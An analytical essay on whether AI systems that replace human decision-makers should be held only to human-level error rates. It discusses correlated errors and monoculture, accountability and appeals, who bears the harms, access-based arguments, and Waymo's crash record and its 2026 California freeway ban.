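The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues defended equal treatment on different grounds in 2019. Critics often demand that an algorithm reveal exactly how it reached a decision, which Zerilli and colleagues say no judge or loan officer can do, since people often misidentify their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. If officials insist on a simple, transparent system that makes more mistakes, the harm falls on the people it misjudges.

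Their argument is about explanations, though, and doesn't extend neatly to error rates. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI could be much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Otherwise, they ask, why adopt AI, apart from efficiency?

### Which human?

An AI can match a human and still make things worse. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Each car would be as good as drivers society already accepts. But young drivers crash more than older ones, and the harm is limited because there are few young drivers and they improve within a few years. A fleet with their skills could be much more dangerous than today's traffic.

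The same problem arises for advice. Here are some invented rates of grave error for four ways of handling the same cases:

| Who decides | Grave errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| An average adviser | 30 |
| An AI alone | 20 |
| A careful professional | 15 |
| An average adviser who consults the AI | 10 |

The AI beats the average adviser but not the careful one. If advisers already consult the AI, replacing them with it would double the number of errors. In some professions, people who use AI are becoming the realistic comparison. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, surveys suggest that most American federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. A person with an AI isn't always better than the AI alone, because the person may overrule good advice or accept bad advice without checking it, so researchers have to measure how the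 two perform together.

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a direct test of moral parity. It adapts a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge discusses ethics with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine could fail that test by giving noticeably better answers than the person, so they proposed a comparative version in which the judge decides which of the two is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

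Allen and colleagues recognised that this might still be too low a standard, since people often fall short of their own moral ideals. Counting comparisons also doesn't show how bad the worst answers are. A machine that gave slightly better answers than a person in 95 of 100 comparisons and told the user to ignore a beating in the other five would pass easily. Weighting answers by severity would expose this problem, but the test doesn't do so.

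The judges may also reward good writing. In a version of the test with GPT-4, 299 American adults compared moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and rated the AI's reasoning above people's on almost every quality, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. But they were judging short written evaluations, and an adviser who writes persuasively may still give bad advice.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow rejects every benchmark based on what people actually do. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't justify it by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow argues that when innocent lives are at stake, the relevant standard may be perfection, which it is reasonable to expect of people even though they seldom achieve it. On this view, sending a machine that will predictably fall short is defensible only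 if the number of deaths is all that matters.

Sparrow is right that a soldier has no excuse for wrongly killing civilians. But a commander who must send either soldiers or robots is choosing between two forces that will both wrongly kill some civilians. The disagreement is about whether it matters that the soldiers could have chosen to do right, while the robots were expected to fail at a known rate. That difference may affect how much blame the commander deserves, but it's a weak reason to expose civilians to the more dangerous force.

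Comparing an AI with the people it would replace shows whether switching would reduce errors now, but not whether those people were good enough or whether the developer may stop improving the AI.

### One mistake, a thousand times

In a hypothetical week, a thousand hospitals each face the same clear case, in which a competent patient refuses treatment and a relative wants the doctors to overrule her. Anyone who decides the case has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. The average is 20 errors however the hospitals arrange the decision, but the spread around that average depends greatly on the arrangement.

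| Who decides | Average number of errors | What is likely to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand independent advisers | 20 | About 20 errors, give or take 4 |
| Five independent models, each serving 200 hospitals | 20 | No errors (90%) or 200 errors (9%) |
| One shared model that always gives the same answer | 20 | No errors (98%) or 1,000 errors (2%) |

Hospitals that can correct 20 mistakes in a week may be unable to correct a thousand, and when every hospital gives the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake. A regulator who looked only at the average number of mistakes would miss both problems.

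Errors that many decision-makers make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they also spoil second opinions. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose three judges each err in 10% of cases, independently of one another, and decide by majority vote. The panel's error rate is then 2.8%. If three copies of a model with the same 10% error rate replace the judges and always agree, their error rate as a panel stays at 10%. An AI could therefore match each judge and still do much worse than the panel it replaced.

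Economists and computer scientists call heavy reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built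 them.

Copies of one model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions in a simulated market. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%). The average correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

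10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

So the ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests this is because the models learn from much of the same internet text and companies fine-tune them in similar ways. But some correlation between forecasting errors is inevitable. Two sensible people who give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will make the same error whichever way it lands. Without human forecasts of the same questions, it's hard to say how much of the correlation reflects a flaw the models share.

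*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point more generally, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect. Suppose two models each err on 100 of 1,000 cases. If every case were equally hard, independent models would share about 10 errors. But if all the errors fall on 200 hard cases, where each model is wrong half the time, they would share about 50 without having influenced each other.

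People also find some cases harder than others, so their errors overlap too. A panel of three people who were each right half the time on those 200 hard cases would still be wrong on half of them, and its overall error rate would be 10%, not 2.8%. The fair comparison is between the overlap in models' errors and the overlap in people's, but none of these measurements provides that comparison for moral cases.

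Shared errors have some advantages. A developer who finds a mistake can correct it in every hospital at once, whereas a thousand advisers would each need retraining. People with similar cases also get the same treatment. And the damage from shared errors is easy to exaggerate. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank them, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with well under 1% if the firms had ranked people at random. But some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

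Correlated errors are a reason to demand a lower error rate from AI and to change how institutions use it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers about individual people. A hospital group could choose two such models that make different mistakes and send a case to a person whenever their answers differ. Whoever tests the models also needs some independence from them. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. A test that relies on an AI grader could therefore make a model look closer to human performance than it is.

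### Different mistakes, different victims

Two systems with equal error rates can harm different people. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. American drivers killed about 7,500 pedestrians in 2022, so tripling the risk would mean about 22,500 deaths, just over half of today's road total of about 40,000. The roads would be safer overall, but people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would bear the remaining risk.

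A chatbot could shift harm in the same way. Suppose that when people ask friends for advice about quarrels, bad advice harms the person who asked in 40 cases out of 1,000 and someone else in 10. A chatbot that is careful with its users but tends to take their side might harm the user in 10 cases and someone else in 20. Total harm would fall from 50 cases to 30, but harm to people who never chose to consult the chatbot would double.

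Anyone who replaces people with AI should therefore count the victims in each group separately. Waymo found that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The cars didn't protect their passengers at other people's expense. No developer has published a comparable count of harm to the partners, relatives and colleagues whom chatbot users ask about.

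Another worry is that new kinds of mistakes can do more harm than familiar ones, because nobody is checking for them. Institutions have spent centuries learning to guard against human failings. Courts make judges step aside when they have a personal interest in a case, and hospitals limit shifts because tired doctors make mistakes. These precautions do little against a model that changes its verdict because a question ends in "stay" instead of "quit".

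A fair comparison, though, has to count the human failings that AI would remove as well as the new ones it would introduce. Computers don't drive drunk, and Arkin's robots wouldn't take revenge for a dead comrade. The unfamiliarity of an error should matter only if it makes the error more harmful or harder to catch, and both can be measured. For example, evaluators could insert known human and AI errors into real case files and see how many the hospital's reviewers catch. If they catch 80% of the human errors and 40% of the AI's, an AI that errs as often as humans would leave three times as many errors uncorrected.

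### Who answers for it?

When a doctor wrongly overrules a patient, the patient can demand reasons, complain, and see someone take the blame. She can't get any of this from software. Arkin lists assigning responsibility for an armed robot's actions among the unsolved problems.

Lowering the AI's error rate would not resolve this objection. If the rate fell from 2% to 1%, half as many people would be wronged, but each of them would still have nobody to answer to them, and the same is true of any rate above zero. The objection instead supports giving a named person or organisation the power to reverse the decision and the duty to explain it and compensate anyone it harmed.

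European data protection law already takes this approach. It restricts decisions made solely by machines when they seriously affect someone, rather than setting an acceptable error rate. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

A lower error rate can make up for the lack of an appeals process. Suppose officials err in 4% of cases and appeals correct half of those errors, leaving 2% of cases wrongly decided. An AI that errs in 3% of cases makes fewer errors than the officials, but if nobody can appeal its decisions, it leaves more people wronged. It would have to err in fewer than 2% of cases to leave fewer people wronged. With an equally effective appeals process, the same AI with its 3% error rate would leave only 1.5% of cases wrongly decided, which is fewer than the officials leave.

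Zerilli and colleagues doubt that a machine's immunity to punishment justifies holding it to a stricter standard of transparency. They argue that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives. This may address the worry about the machine's incentives, but its developer has motives too, including profit. People also want more from accountability than deterrence. A woman whose doctors forced treatment on her may want an explanation and an apology whether or not they prevent the next mistake.

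In a lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, the legal scholar Eric Posner, who compared GPT-5 with federal judges, said that an AI can write a plausible legal argument, but its stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. He sees a similar gap between how human judges justify their rulings and how they reach them. That supports Zerilli's view that people are opaque too.

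In practice, a judge's published reasons still differ from an AI's because lawyers can cite them in later cases, and a higher court can reverse the ruling if the reasons are unsound. An AI's reasons could be used in the same way if the institution that used the AI had to stand by them. Posner would still leave close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." In such cases, there may be no error for the AI to avoid, so its accuracy is irrelevant.

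Some people object to a machine deciding at all. Sparrow argues that killing someone in war must involve a relationship between two people, in which the killer recognises the other's humanity. When an autonomous weapon picks its own target, nobody decides that this particular person should die. But Sparrow concedes that an officer who launches such a weapon may be no different from one who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates without knowing who is there. If the robot is only a tool, the officer is the killer, and whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow still thinks the argument is strong enough to support a ban.

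If Sparrow is right, it would be wrong to use even a weapon that made no errors, so reducing errors would not answer his objection. But his argument seems much weaker for decisions that don't involve killing. Few people would feel, for example, that a chatbot had denied their humanity by telling them to apologise to their sister.

### When nobody else would help

Parity can also be too strict. If a person has no friends to ask and no money for a counsellor, her alternative to an AI is no advice at all, so an AI that makes more moral errors than a human adviser might still help her.

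For her, the AI is worth consulting if the good it does outweighs the harm. Say that right advice is worth 10 units to the average user and wrong advice costs 40. If e is the error rate, the AI helps on average when

(1 − e) × 10 > e × 40

which means e is below 20%. An AI that errs 10% of the time would give each user an average benefit of 9 − 4 = 5 units. A counsellor who errs 5% of the time would give 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. Requiring the AI to match the counsellor would deprive people who have no counsellor of those 5 units.

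However, an AI open to everyone also attracts people who would otherwise have asked the counsellor, and each of them loses 2.5 units by switching. If 600 of 1,000 users had nobody else to ask, the gain would be 600 × 5 = 3,000 units and the loss 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 units. The AI would do more harm than good if more than two-thirds of its users had given up a counsellor for it. A developer who defends a high error rate by pointing to people without help should therefore find out how many of its users had nobody else to ask.

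The availability of AI can also lead to the loss of the human alternative. A health service might close its counselling line because patients can use a chatbot, then defend the chatbot on the grounds that patients have nobody else. Sparrow criticises a similar argument about war. Civilians may say they would rather face robots than badly trained soldiers, but an army that threatens them with one or the other can't treat their answer as free consent. An organisation that has taken away people's better option shouldn't be held to a lower standard because that option is gone.

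Cheap AI help is also likely to increase the total number of mistakes. Koopman notes that cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more, so that deaths rise even if each mile is somewhat safer. Similarly, if an AI made half as many errors per question as people's friends do, but people asked it five times as many questions, they would get two and a half times as many wrong answers. They would also get many more right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra questions were and who suffers when the answers are wrong, since a user can accept a 10% risk of bad advice for herself but not for the brother she is asking about.

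### Safer cars, barred from the freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, have the best record of any AI that has replaced people in a dangerous task. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, whoever was at fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of 1,025. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

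In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 areas.

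The crash record may reveal little about safety on freeways, so the ban isn't necessarily a rejection of parity. In an earlier version of its analysis, Waymo compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. If the latest figures use the same benchmark, the cars could have 82% fewer injury crashes on those streets and still be dangerous at a freeway construction site. Workers there stand close to fast traffic, and a single mistake could kill several of them. There have been only a few such incidents, so the absence of injuries so far is weak evidence of safety.

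The per-mile figures also slightly overstate how safe the cars are. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. A human-driven car always has a driver who could be injured, but an empty Waymo has nobody inside. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be 64% below the human rate per mile instead of 82%, which would still be a large improvement.

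California stopped the cars where they had repeatedly failed to recognise a danger, but it did not demand perfection. It let them continue on city streets, where most of the evidence about their safety comes from. This approach fits Koopman's list of separate requirements, one of which is that a car should never do anything for which a human driver could lose their licence, such as driving around a police roadblock.

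A regulator could treat moral advice in the same way. If a chatbot gave better advice than people about most quarrels but repeatedly told victims of domestic violence to confront their partners, the regulator could stop it from advising on violence and let it keep advising on other matters.

Waymo's record does not show that AI has better moral judgment than people. Its cars avoid crashes mainly by seeing well, reacting quickly and never getting drunk or tired, and hardly any of those 841 avoided crashes would have involved a moral dilemma. In contested moral cases, unlike in crashes, fewer "wrong" answers may only mean that the AI sides with the majority more often.

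The data on car crashes are also much better than the data on moral errors. A crash that injures someone usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report, and governments have recorded human crashes for decades, so Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers. When a chatbot persuades someone to cut off an innocent friend, nobody files a report, and nobody has counted how often friends, priests and newspaper columnists do the same.
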